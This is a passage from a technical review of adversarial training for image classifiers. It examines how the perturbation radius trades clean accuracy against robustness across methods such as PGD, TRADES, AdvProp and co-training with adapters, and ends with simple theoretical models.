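At 12/255, both methods lost about nine points of clean accuracy and gained a little over two points of robust accuracy. At 16/255, both clean and robust accuracy were lower than at 8/255. This reversal has to happen at some radius. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a large enough drop in clean accuracy also lowers accuracy under a moderate attack.

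Sridhar and colleagues found the same pattern at smaller test radii. Their small network did best against an attack of 2/255 when trained at 4/255, and against 4/255 when trained at 8/255. They recommend increasing the training radius until the error under the expected attack begins to rise, though a developer who also cares about clean accuracy has reason to stop earlier.

The clean accuracy figures reported for the small network seem far too high at large training radii. The network reportedly scored 88.79% when trained at 2/255 and still 83.50% at 12/255, where the eight-radius runs found 71.24%. Yet under an attack of radius 12/255, the two networks trained at that radius had similar accuracy, 39.27% for the small network and 39.93% for the one from the eight-radius runs. The small network trained at 12/255 lost 12.5 points to an attack of 2/255, then only about six points for each further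 2/255. Accuracy usually falls smoothly as the attack radius grows, and a smooth curve through the attacked results would put clean accuracy at around 77%. On images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, accuracy fell by 12.6 points between the networks trained at 2/255 and 12/255, more than twice the reported fall on clean images. An error in the clean figures at large radii seems more likely than a real plateau.

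The same study's baseline is also misleading. Its standard network reached only 85.58% accuracy, about nine points below the standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, so adversarial training at radii up to 6/255 appears to improve clean accuracy. The training schedule probably explains the low baseline. Standard training ended after 50 passes through the data, before the learning rate's first scheduled drop at 75. The adversarially trained network ran for 200 passes, and its best checkpoint came just after that drop.

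### Failed training at large radii

Clean accuracy can be surprisingly high at a large radius because the network has not become robust to strong attacks. This often happens when training uses a one-step attack. Up to some radius, one-step training works about as well as PGD. Beyond it, the network is robust only to the one-step attack, and its accuracy under a stronger attack suddenly drops to around zero, which is called catastrophic overfitting. The loss surface inside the perturbation ball becomes so uneven that the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to a damaging perturbation.

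In the 2022 runs with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, plain one-step training gave 73.39% clean and 44.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. At 10/255, clean accuracy rose to 82.60% and robust accuracy fell to 0.07%. Judged by clean accuracy alone, the larger budget would look nine points better. The small residual network failed the same way at 8/255. By 16/255 it had 77.14% clean accuracy, fifteen points more than the network trained with ten-step PGD, but no robustness.

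Failed training can also sharply lower clean accuracy. On SVHN at 12/255, the wide network trained with GradAlign classified only 19.53% of clean images correctly because it gave practically every image the same label. The noisy one-step method, with a reduced step size, reached 87.52% with the same architecture. Almost all of the difference must come from training, since this architecture can do much better at the same radius.

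Ten-step PGD seems to avoid both kinds of collapse at these radii. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, its networks averaged 32.22% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.64 points across runs. Two-step PGD averaged 9.60% with a standard deviation of 13.37 points, so some of its runs must have failed. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't explain the steady decline in clean accuracy in the ten-step runs, although subtler failures are still possible.

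TRADES is a good example of such a failure. Addepalli and colleagues tested each network with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA, another strong gradient-based attack, at 16/255:

| Training method | Training radius | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
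| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |

TRADES trained at 16/255 did worse than TRADES trained at 8/255 on every measure, including robustness at 16/255. AWP shows the same pattern less severely. Both methods lost clean accuracy at the larger radius without gaining robustness. The network architecture is the same at both radii, so weights existed that were better at 16/255 than the ones training produced there. TRADES's loss of only 0.7 points of clean accuracy per 1/255 is therefore a poor estimate of how much clean accuracy a model must lose to become robust at 16/255.

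TRADES minimises a penalty on changed predictions, so the 16/255 network could have a lower penalty than the 8/255 network while making more mistakes. The penalty's weight, β, could also be wrong for the larger radius. Predictions change more at 16/255, so a weight that works at 8/255 may let the penalty dominate the clean loss. In either case, the result is better evidence about this way of training than about what any network can do at that radius.

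PGD training at 16/255 gained 11.0 points of accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 but lost 16.2 points on clean images. At least part of that loss may be necessary for robustness at that radius. One proposed reason is that some perturbations at 16/255 change the image's true label. The question is whether better training can reach similar robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

Addepalli and colleagues cite work by Shaeiri and colleagues, who found that the loss in ordinary adversarial training stops falling very early when the radius is large. This can happen when a large-radius attack makes the network misclassify nearly every image early in training. Confident wrong answers have a high loss, and the network can quickly reach a much lower one by giving each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image. The loss is then ln 10, or about 2.30, whatever the attacker does. But these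 even probabilities remove most of the signal the network needs to learn real differences between the classes. The SVHN network that gave nearly the same answer for every image ended up in a similar state.

### Radius schedules, fine-tuning and early-stopped attacks

If a large radius is too hard for an untrained network, training can begin with a smaller one. Addepalli and colleagues' method keeps the radius at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then increases it linearly to 16/255 in the last epoch. They say that the fixed radius at the start builds robustness faster and that the gradual increase makes later training more stable.

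Their full method also treats some perturbed images differently because those images may no longer show the original class. But in one version they switched off both parts that do this, leaving something close to ordinary adversarial training with a rising radius. This version is the most useful one for judging the schedule:

| Training up to 16/255 | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
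| PGD, fixed radius | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 |
| AWP, fixed radius | 71.63 | 40.85 | 15.92 |
| AWP-based, rising radius | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 |

With the rising radius, the network had 5.5 points more clean accuracy than fixed-radius AWP and about nine points more robustness at each attack radius. Compared with the network trained with PGD, it was nearly as robust at 16/255 and had 12.2 points more clean accuracy. AWP trained at 8/255 reached 80.47% clean accuracy, so doubling the final radius lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points with the schedule and 8.8 points without it.

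This suggests that well over half of AWP's loss between 8/255 and 16/255 came from how the network was trained. The schedule may not account for all of the improvement, since Addepalli and colleagues also changed the loss that guides the attack and enlarged the perturbation used in the weight step. They tested the second change separately in their full method, and it affected clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. The comparison also favors the schedule because its radius averages about 8.5/255 over training, so the network spends much less time under the largest perturbations than one trained at 16/255 throughout. Still, the network trained with the schedule is more robust at 16/255 than AWP trained at either fixed radius.

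Addepalli and colleagues attribute the large drop in clean accuracy to perturbed images that no longer look like their original class. Their ablation is consistent with this, because the parts of their method designed for such images raised clean accuracy from 77.16% to 80.24%, though robustness under GAMA at 16/255 fell from 24.93% to 22.73%. But the rising-radius version without those parts already had clean accuracy 5.5 points higher than fixed-radius AWP, which is a larger gain. On these figures, poor training reduced AWP's clean accuracy more than such images did.

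Shaeiri and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy called extended adversarial training, which trains a network at 8/255 as usual and then fine-tunes it at 16/255 for only five passes through the data. The network has already learned useful features before it trains on the larger perturbations, so it is less likely to end up assigning every class the same probability.

It is unclear how much clean accuracy the short fine-tuning saves. Addepalli and colleagues adjusted every competing method to about 80% clean accuracy, so their main comparison shows only differences in robustness. At that level, fine-tuning helped PGD training very little. With it, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 49.52% rather than 48.68%, but accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 was 17.81% rather than 18.18%. Fine-tuning may avoid the worst failures of training at 16/255 from the start, but in this test it did not produce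 a clearly better balance of clean accuracy and robustness than ordinary training at a well-chosen radius.

Friendly adversarial training reduces the difficulty image by image. While searching for a perturbation, it counts how often the network misclassifies the image and stops once the count reaches a limit. The limit is low early in training, so the perturbed image ends up just on the wrong side of the decision boundary instead of far beyond it. The limit rises as training continues, which makes the attack stronger.

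With a training radius of 8/255, friendly adversarial training gave 84.36% clean accuracy, 3.2 points more than PGD training, but was 0.4 points less robust under AutoAttack. With a training radius of 16/255, its advantage in clean accuracy grew to 10.3 points. This second friendly network was also 1.1 points more robust than its PGD counterpart to attacks at 8/255, but 3.8 points less robust to attacks at 16/255. Part of the advantage in clean accuracy therefore comes from accepting less robustness at the full radius. Because of the limit on misclassifications, many training images never move as far as the nominal radius allows, so friendly training at 16/255 is less demanding than PGD training at 16/255. Still, raising the radius of friendly training from 8/255 to 16/255 added 7.8 points of robustness under GAMA at 16/255 and lost 9.1 points of clean accuracy, a better trade-off than PGD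 training achieved.

Sitawarin and colleagues developed a related method, Adversarial Training with Early Stopping (ATES). It stops the search when the probability of a wrong class exceeds that of the correct class by a set margin, and raises the margin during training. In the comparison at about 80% clean accuracy, the ATES network had 49.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 18.36% under GAMA at 16/255. Both figures are within half a point of those for PGD training, so stopping the search by margin made little difference there.

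Changing the loss can also slow the fall in clean accuracy. In the 2022 one-step experiments, adding a penalty from guided adversarial training (GAT) to the noisy one-step attack produced an ordinary trade-off at 8/255, lowering clean accuracy from 80.58% to 78.28% and raising robust accuracy from 48.12% to 51.80%. At 14/255, the penalty improved both, raising clean accuracy from 67.11% to 70.84% and robust accuracy from 32.11% to 32.71%. Between those radii, clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points per 1/255 with the penalty, compared with 2.2 without it. At least some of the clean accuracy that the plain method lost at 14/255 could therefore be recovered without reducing robustness.

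### The position at the benchmark radii

Most later work has tried to improve results at the customary radii instead of measuring larger ones. RobustBench uses the same L∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as Gavrikov (2022) notes in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, but the two tests are not equally demanding. In the eight-radius runs, raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the small network's clean accuracy by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

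Without extra images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed between the 2020 and 2022 results at L∞ 8/255. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 85.29%, with 57.20% under AutoAttack, using a 70-layer network. In 2022, Addepalli and colleagues reached 85.32% and 58.04% with a 34-layer network. Their training radius rose to 16/255, yet clean accuracy was almost the same as the 85.36% AWP reached on that architecture, and robustness at 8/255 was 1.9 points higher. On the 34-layer network, a well-designed schedule and loss removed the loss of clean accuracy from the larger nominal radius, at least compared with the usual training at 8/255.

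Adversarially trained models still have lower clean accuracy than models given standard training, as Bunzel's comparison of matched architectures showed, and researchers are still working on the trade-off with small networks. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) test their remedy on ResNet-18 and other networks, and use a budget of 8/255 in their motivating experiments. They also describe ReBAT, a recent method based on viewing training as a contest between the network and the attacker, which can strengthen the attack to keep the two in balance. With such methods, the difficulty of adversarial training depends on more than the radius, so two networks trained with the same nominal budget can differ in clean accuracy by ten points or more, as those trained with PGD and friendly training did at 16/255.

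## Very small radii, where the cost vanishes or becomes a gain

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at an L∞ radius of 2/255 still lowers clean accuracy by a few points. At much smaller radii, the loss can shrink until it is no larger than the noise between training runs. Several groups have also raised clean accuracy above that of standard training by adding adversarial images to the clean ones. These are different effects, although both suggest that a small budget is harmless or even useful. A network trained only on tiny perturbations ends up slightly robust and about as accurate as one trained normally, while networks that gain accuracy from added adversarial images have had almost no robustness in the mode that produces the gain, at least where researchers have measured it.

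### Training only on adversarial images

The networks released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* include some trained with very small budgets. The researchers trained four residual networks from scratch on ImageNet at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5, using the same schedule and a three-step attack. The table gives clean accuracy at the six smallest radii, with the change from standard training in brackets.

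| L2 radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, double width | ResNet-50, quadruple width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 (+0.11) | 75.68 (−0.12) | 77.25 (+0.28) | 78.02 (+0.11) |
| 0.03 | 69.24 (−0.55) | 75.76 (−0.04) | 77.26 (+0.29) | 77.87 (−0.04) |
| 0.05 | 69.15 (−0.64) | 75.59 (−0.21) | 77.17 (+0.20) | 77.77 (−0.14) |
| 0.1 | 68.77 (−1.02) | 74.78 (−1.02) | 76.74 (−0.23) | 77.64 (−0.27) |
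| 0.25 | 67.43 (−2.36) | 74.14 (−1.66) | 76.21 (−0.76) | 77.10 (−0.81) |
| 0.5 | 65.49 (−4.30) | 73.16 (−2.64) | 75.11 (−1.86) | 76.52 (−1.39) |

Up to a radius of 0.05, three of the four networks stay within 0.3 points of their clean accuracy under standard training. The double-width network gains 0.2 to 0.3 points at the three smallest radii. These gains are weak evidence of a real benefit because all three use the same baseline figure, so a single standard run that scored slightly low by chance would produce all of them.

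These budgets are tiny. With an L2 radius of 0.05, an attacker can change 162 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image by 1/255 each, or all of them by 0.03/255, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. The usual ImageNet radius of 3.0 is 60 times as large.

At 0.5/255, the smallest L∞ radius in the same family, ResNet-50 loses 2.07 points of clean accuracy and ResNet-18 loses 3.66. The corners of that L∞ ball are 0.76 from the image in L2 distance, so it is a far larger budget than L2 0.05. ResNet-50 also loses somewhat more at L2 0.5, so these results don't show that L∞ budgets are more harmful than L2 ones.

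On ImageNet, larger networks lose less clean accuracy. At an L2 radius of 0.5, ResNet-18 loses 4.30 points and the widest network loses 1.39. At the usual radius of 3.0, they lose 16.67 and 8.24 points. In the eight-radius runs on CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell almost as fast for a wide network as for a small one. Size may help more on ImageNet because that dataset is much harder for a small network.

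Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the robustness that such budgets buy. They trained and attacked each network at the same radius:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean: standard → adversarial | Robust: standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2, 0.5 | 99.31 → 99.41 | 94.67 → 97.70 |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.1 | 99.31 → 99.36 | 29.45 → 95.05 |
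| MNIST | L2, 1.5 | 99.31 → 99.24 | 56.42 → 88.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 20/255 | 92.20 → 91.77 | 45.60 → 84.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 92.20 → 89.64 | 0.99 → 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 80/255 | 92.20 → 88.38 | 8.80 → 68.69 |

At an L2 radius of 20/255, or about 0.08, adversarial training makes a network much more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the adversarially trained network makes 43 more mistakes than a normally trained one when the images are clean, and 3,910 fewer when they are attacked. The gains in clean accuracy on MNIST amount to five or ten images and could easily be due to chance. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD, so a stronger attack might lower it.

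The drop in clean accuracy at small radii is easier to see with a stronger baseline. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained an 18-layer residual network that reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10 with standard training, almost three points more than the network Tsipras and colleagues used. Adversarial training lowered this to 93.6% at an L2 radius of 0.1 and to 93.3% at an L∞ radius of 1/255. The similar network in the eight-radius runs reached 91.25% at 2/255. The two studies trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clean accuracy falls by about two points for each of the first two steps of 1/255. If there is a radius at which adversarial training doesn't lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, it is probably well below 1/255.

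Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Standard training gave 86.6%, L∞ training 86.5% and L2 training 86.3%. Kireev and colleagues searched L∞ radii from 0.01/255 to 4/255 and selected for performance on corrupted images rather than clean accuracy.

### When training images are scarce

Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With small subsets, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on clean test images than the standard ones, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added images, and eventually the standard networks became more accurate.

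They explain this by treating adversarial training as a form of data augmentation, altering training images in ways that leave the label unchanged. A network trained on few images can learn accidental patterns, such as a pixel that happens to be slightly brighter in most of its pictures of sevens. A small perturbation can reverse a pattern that weak, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it. With more images, the accidental patterns average out, and the attack then mainly suppresses faint patterns that do help on clean images, so clean accuracy falls.

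The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ignoring small pixel changes may matter less for classifying photographs than for classifying digits. That is plausible, though their experiments don't separate this effect from other differences between the datasets.

### Blur, noise and fog

A small budget can also improve accuracy on corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five levels of severity. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, a standard network, trained without adversarial examples, classified 74.6% of these images correctly. Adversarial training at 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training at 8/255 lowered it slightly, to 73.8%.

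The corrupted images are about ten times farther from the originals than the L2 training radius of 0.1, so robustness to tiny worst-case changes must extend to much larger ordinary ones. A radius large enough to reduce clean accuracy also reduces accuracy on corrupted images.

The choice of radius probably explains part of a disagreement in the literature. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog or altered contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used published robust networks without adjusting the radius for corrupted images. But the radius can't explain all of the disagreement, because on ImageNet-100 even their best-performing radii improved accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.2 points in L∞ and 0.9 in L2.

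### Adding adversarial images to the clean ones

Co-training keeps the clean images and uses the adversarial ones as additional training data. With a weight α between 0 and 1, the loss for an image is:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Setting α to 1 gives standard training, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. With a fully shared network, values in between often give intermediate results. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on half clean and half adversarial images at 8/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.72%, compared with 79.57% for purely adversarial training and 92.20% for standard training. Robust accuracy was 37.56%, compared with 41.93% for purely adversarial training.

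Researchers still leave some training images unperturbed to recover clean accuracy. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) leave half of each batch clean, choosing the images by the direction of their perturbations. The half-and-half result on CIFAR-10 is a useful control for such methods, because leaving half of each batch clean recovers several points of clean accuracy however the images are chosen.

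Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images was not enough to beat standard training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation was the problem. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each internal feature's mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Adversarial images produce features with different means and standard deviations from clean ones, so statistics computed over both may not suit either.

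In the first experiment, networks were trained on adversarial images and then on clean ones. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, reached 81.7% on ImageNet with standard training, 78.2% with adversarial training at 4/255, and 81.5% with the two-phase sequence. The much larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.5% with standard training and 84.8% with the sequence. So the adversarial phase had left something useful in the large network's weights, although the clean phase may have overwritten part of it.

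Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds at once and gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the clean batch, with the network using the second set of layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main set.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial batch with the second set.
4. Add the two losses and update the network.

The network uses all its other weights for both kinds of image. After training, the developer discards the second set and uses the network like any other.

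AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy to 85.2%, a gain of 0.7 points. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. This fits the idea that adversarial images prevent overfitting, since larger networks can overfit more. Xie and colleagues tried radii from 1/255 to 4/255 and reported the best result for each network, which slightly overstates the method's benefit.

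AdvProp does not always improve clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues used it to train an 18-layer network, which reached 94.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.4 points below standard training. They chose the radius for accuracy on corrupted images, so another radius might have given higher clean accuracy. If the benefit of AdvProp grows with network size, this small network also had less to gain.

### A separate token instead of separate normalisation

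Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested whether separate batch statistics explained AdvProp's success. They co-trained 50-layer residual networks on clean and adversarial ImageNet images, with an L∞ radius of 4/255. When both kinds of image shared all the normalisation layers, accuracy under attack fell to nearly zero by the end of training.

To test whether mixed batch statistics had caused the collapse, the researchers tried layer normalisation and group normalisation, which normalise each image separately, without batch statistics. Robustness still collapsed. They then returned to batch normalisation, shared the statistics between both kinds of image, and separated only the learned scales and offsets. This network matched the robust accuracy of AdvProp's design, which was above 34%, so separating these parameters was enough without separating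 the statistics.

They call such parameters adapters, small sets of weights that let one network serve several kinds of data. To find out how few were needed, they used a vision transformer called ViT-B16, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An additional classification token starts from learned values instead of image content and exchanges information with the patch tokens as they pass through the network. In this version, the final classifier averages the patch tokens and leaves out the classification token, which can therefore affect the answer only by influencing the patch tokens.

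Rebuffi and colleagues gave the network two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. This adds 768 numbers to a network with 86 million. Using the clean token puts the network in clean mode, and using the adversarial token puts it in robust mode. They measured robust accuracy at 4/255 with 40 steps of PGD:

| Training on ImageNet | Mode | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
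|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | single | 82.64 | 0 |
| Adversarial | single | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Co-training, everything shared | single | 82.37 | 0 |
| Co-training, separate token | clean | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Co-training, separate token | robust | 77.69 | 49.87 |

In clean mode, the network's clean accuracy is 0.92 points higher than with standard training, but an attacker can fool it on practically every image. In robust mode, it withstands about half of the attacks, and its clean accuracy is 4.95 points below standard training. Ordinary adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 5.76 points and is 6.32 points more robust than robust mode. The extra token therefore lets the developer choose, for each use, between a more accurate network and a more robust one, but the robust one still loses clean accuracy.

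That choice is awkward in practice because whoever runs the network would need to know whether an image had been attacked. The researchers therefore blended the two tokens, which gave intermediate levels of clean and robust accuracy. In their best network, clean accuracy was 83.05% with 70% of the clean token and 82.38% with 60%. Standard training gave a clean accuracy between these two, so a blend needs more than 60% of the clean token to keep the gain.

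Separate normalisation parameters and separate copies of the patch-embedding layer each gave almost the same results as separate tokens. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory for why 768 numbers make so much difference. Sharing all the parameters doesn't always destroy robustness. The half-and-half CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues had no adapters and were nearly as robust as the fully adversarial ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the training attack on ImageNet took only two steps, which may be too few when a network has no separate parameters.

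Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4, which puts more weight on the adversarial images, raised clean accuracy in clean mode from 83.56% to 83.76% and robust accuracy in robust mode from 49.87% to 52.19%. These gains make more sense if the adversarial images improve the weights that both modes share than if training is a simple compromise between two goals.

Tests on other data support this. The clean mode averaged 61.18% across eight test sets based on ImageNet, including sketches and corrupted photographs, compared with 55.84% for standard training. On the corrupted photographs alone, it gained 5.5 points, while ordinary adversarial training at the same 4/255 lost nine points. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on five other datasets, the co-trained network averaged 88.40%, compared with 87.35% after standard training and 87.29% after adversarial training.

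Purely adversarial training on ImageNet gives residual networks a similar benefit, both when their features stay frozen and when all their weights are fine-tuned. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a 50-layer network with standard pretraining reached 97.14% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after full fine-tuning, compared with 97.69% for one adversarially pretrained at a radius of 0.5/255 and 98.01% for one pretrained at 8/255.

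### How the gain changes with the radius

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven smaller datasets with a smaller transformer. SUN-397 consists of scenes, RESISC-45 of aerial photographs, and DMLab of frames from a simulated 3D environment. The table gives clean accuracy after standard training and, in clean mode, after co-training at four L∞ radii:

| Dataset | Standard | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
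|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48 | 99.56 | 99.67 | 99.68 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.63 | 96.68 | 97.07 | 97.00 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.21 | 80.88 | 81.02 | 80.97 | 81.27 |
| SVHN | 97.88 | 98.38 | 98.14 | 97.83 | 96.18 |
| SUN-397 | 65.24 | 67.08 | 67.27 | 67.32 | 65.97 |
| RESISC-45 | 94.03 | 95.09 | 95.20 | 94.86 | 94.12 |
| DMLab | 55.66 | 58.94 | 57.99 | 57.81 | 53.64 |

At radii of 1/255 and 2/255, co-training beats standard training on all seven datasets, but the best radius varies widely between datasets. SVHN and DMLab do best at 1/255. SVHN is 0.05 points below standard training at 4/255, and at 8/255 SVHN and DMLab are 1.7 and 2.0 points below it. CIFAR-100 does best at the largest radius.

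The most striking case is CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rises 2.44 points at 2/255 and is still 1.71 points above standard training at 8/255, the customary benchmark radius. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 7.9 points on the same dataset. The difference can be this large because the network in clean mode never has to classify adversarial images correctly, and the radius affects it only through the shared weights.

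Some of these gains probably reflect weak baselines. Vision transformers trained from scratch on small datasets tend to do worse than convolutional networks, and with standard training the transformer reached 94.63% on CIFAR-10, below the 18-layer residual network's 95.1%. AdvProp slightly lowered the residual network's accuracy, whereas co-training raised the transformer's to 97.07%. That is also well above the residual network's accuracy with standard training, so co-training did more than make up for an unsuitable architecture.

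### The attack must keep working during training

When Rebuffi and colleagues trained on ImageNet with separate tokens and a one-step attack, the gain in clean accuracy became a loss. Clean accuracy was 81.31% with one such attack and 81.00% with another, the noisy N-FGSM, both more than a point below standard training. Robust accuracy was zero, even in robust mode. A two-step attack gave a clean accuracy of 83.56%, and five steps added only 0.04 points.

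The researchers attribute this to catastrophic overfitting. When the perturbed images no longer fool the network during training, they stop being useful as difficult examples. The shared network in their main experiment fits the same pattern, since it lost both its robustness and its gain in clean accuracy. In all of these ImageNet runs, clean accuracy exceeded that of standard training only when the robust mode was actually robust.

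This failure need not occur at small radii. Kireev and colleagues trained with one-step attacks at an L2 radius of 0.1 and found no sign of it. A developer who looks only at clean accuracy could therefore mistake the failure at 4/255 for the loss of accuracy caused by a larger radius.

### Pyramid adversarial training and strong augmentation

Pyramid adversarial training, which Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds together perturbations at several scales, from single pixels to large blocks that become lighter or darker as a whole. Each scale has its own multiplier, so a coarse change can be stronger than a fine one. The total change to a pixel can therefore exceed the stated radius, which means a Pyramid radius of 6/255 isn't directly comparable with an ordinary L∞ radius of 6/255.

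In the ImageNet comparison by Rebuffi and colleagues, a ViT-B16 with Pyramid training and no adapters reached 83.14%, half a point above standard training. This is another sign that adapters aren't always necessary. When they combined each attack with separate tokens and picked the blend that did best across the eight test sets, clean accuracy was 83.62% with Pyramid, 83.36% with ordinary L∞ perturbations and 83.35% with L2 ones. The kind of perturbation seems to matter less than whether training includes adversarial images at all.

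These gains survive a strong baseline in some studies but not in others. Rebuffi and colleagues trained their ImageNet baseline for 300 epochs and augmented the data heavily with random crops, blends of two images, patches pasted from other images and randomly chosen edits. Co-training still added 0.92 points, or 1.12 with the better value of α. It also beat the 83.10% reached by a network that had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

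*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports a less encouraging result, because most of the accuracy gain disappeared when ordinary augmentation had already raised the baseline. Its method learns one multi-scale perturbation for all images and updates it with gradients that training already computes. With one augmentation recipe, this raised accuracy by 1.67 points at a radius of 8/255 and by 1.97 points when the radius followed a schedule. With another recipe, whose baseline was almost seven points higher, the gains were 0.44 and 0.31 points.

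Training only on adversarial images works less well with strong augmentation. Kireev and colleagues tried a variant that perturbs the network's internal activations as well as the image, and added it to AugMix, which mixes several randomly edited copies of a picture. Clean accuracy went from 95.0% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.7% to 86.8% on ImageNet-100. With a stronger version of AugMix, which also penalises inconsistent predictions, clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 88.4% to 87.1%. The variant improved accuracy on corrupted images in every case, so it may still be worthwhile for a developer who expects poor-quality photographs.

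Comparisons at equal numbers of epochs also leave out differences in computation. Standard training needs one forward and backward pass per image, while co-training needs about four with a two-step attack and about seven with AdvProp's five-step attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tested AdvProp with its training cut to 15 epochs, so that the total computation matched standard training, and accuracy dropped sharply, to 66.8%. It then proposed a method that uses much less computation for the adversarial part of training. The universal Pyramid method also reduces computation, and took 26.6 hours where the original Pyramid method took 36.5.

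## What simple models predict about the cost at each radius

Several theories predict how clean accuracy changes with the training radius in models simple enough to solve analytically. Together they reproduce much of the measured curve, including the negligible loss at tiny radii, the faster loss at larger ones, and the gains when training images are scarce. Each relies on at least one assumption that fails for deep networks trained on photographs.

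### A small radius as a penalty on the gradient

Over a short enough distance, the loss is nearly linear in the image. A perturbation δ then changes it by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. An L∞ attacker does the most damage by moving every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which adds ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An L2 attacker moves the image along the gradient, which adds ε times the gradient's L2 length. Both are cases of one formula:

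max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖*

Here ‖g‖* is the dual norm, the largest value of g·δ for a perturbation δ of length 1. It is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) for an L∞ budget and the L2 norm for an L2 budget. At a small radius, adversarial training is therefore close to standard training plus a regulariser, a penalty with weight ε on how sharply the loss changes with the pixel values.

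This helps explain why adversarial training may not reduce clean accuracy at small radii. Suppose that standard training with unlimited data has found the weights with the lowest clean loss. The loss is flat near its minimum, so the penalty moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε but raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε². With limited data, the weights minimise the loss on the training images, but the loss on new images may still have a slope at those weights. The same small move can then either lower or raise the loss on new images in proportion to ε. If it lowers the loss, the reduction outweighs the ε² increase at a small enough radius. This is consistent with the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they used few training images.

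The approximation is inaccurate when the loss is noticeably nonlinear inside the ball, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. The penalty is therefore a poor predictor of how deep networks behave at a radius of 8/255.

For linear models, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove an exact version of the formula for convex losses in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. If a classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the attacker subtracts ε‖w‖* from y(w·x), which must be positive for the prediction to be correct.

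### Two Gaussian classes

Take two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs whose features are independent, with mean yμᵢ and variance 1. For a linear classifier with weights w, y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. An L∞ attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁, so:

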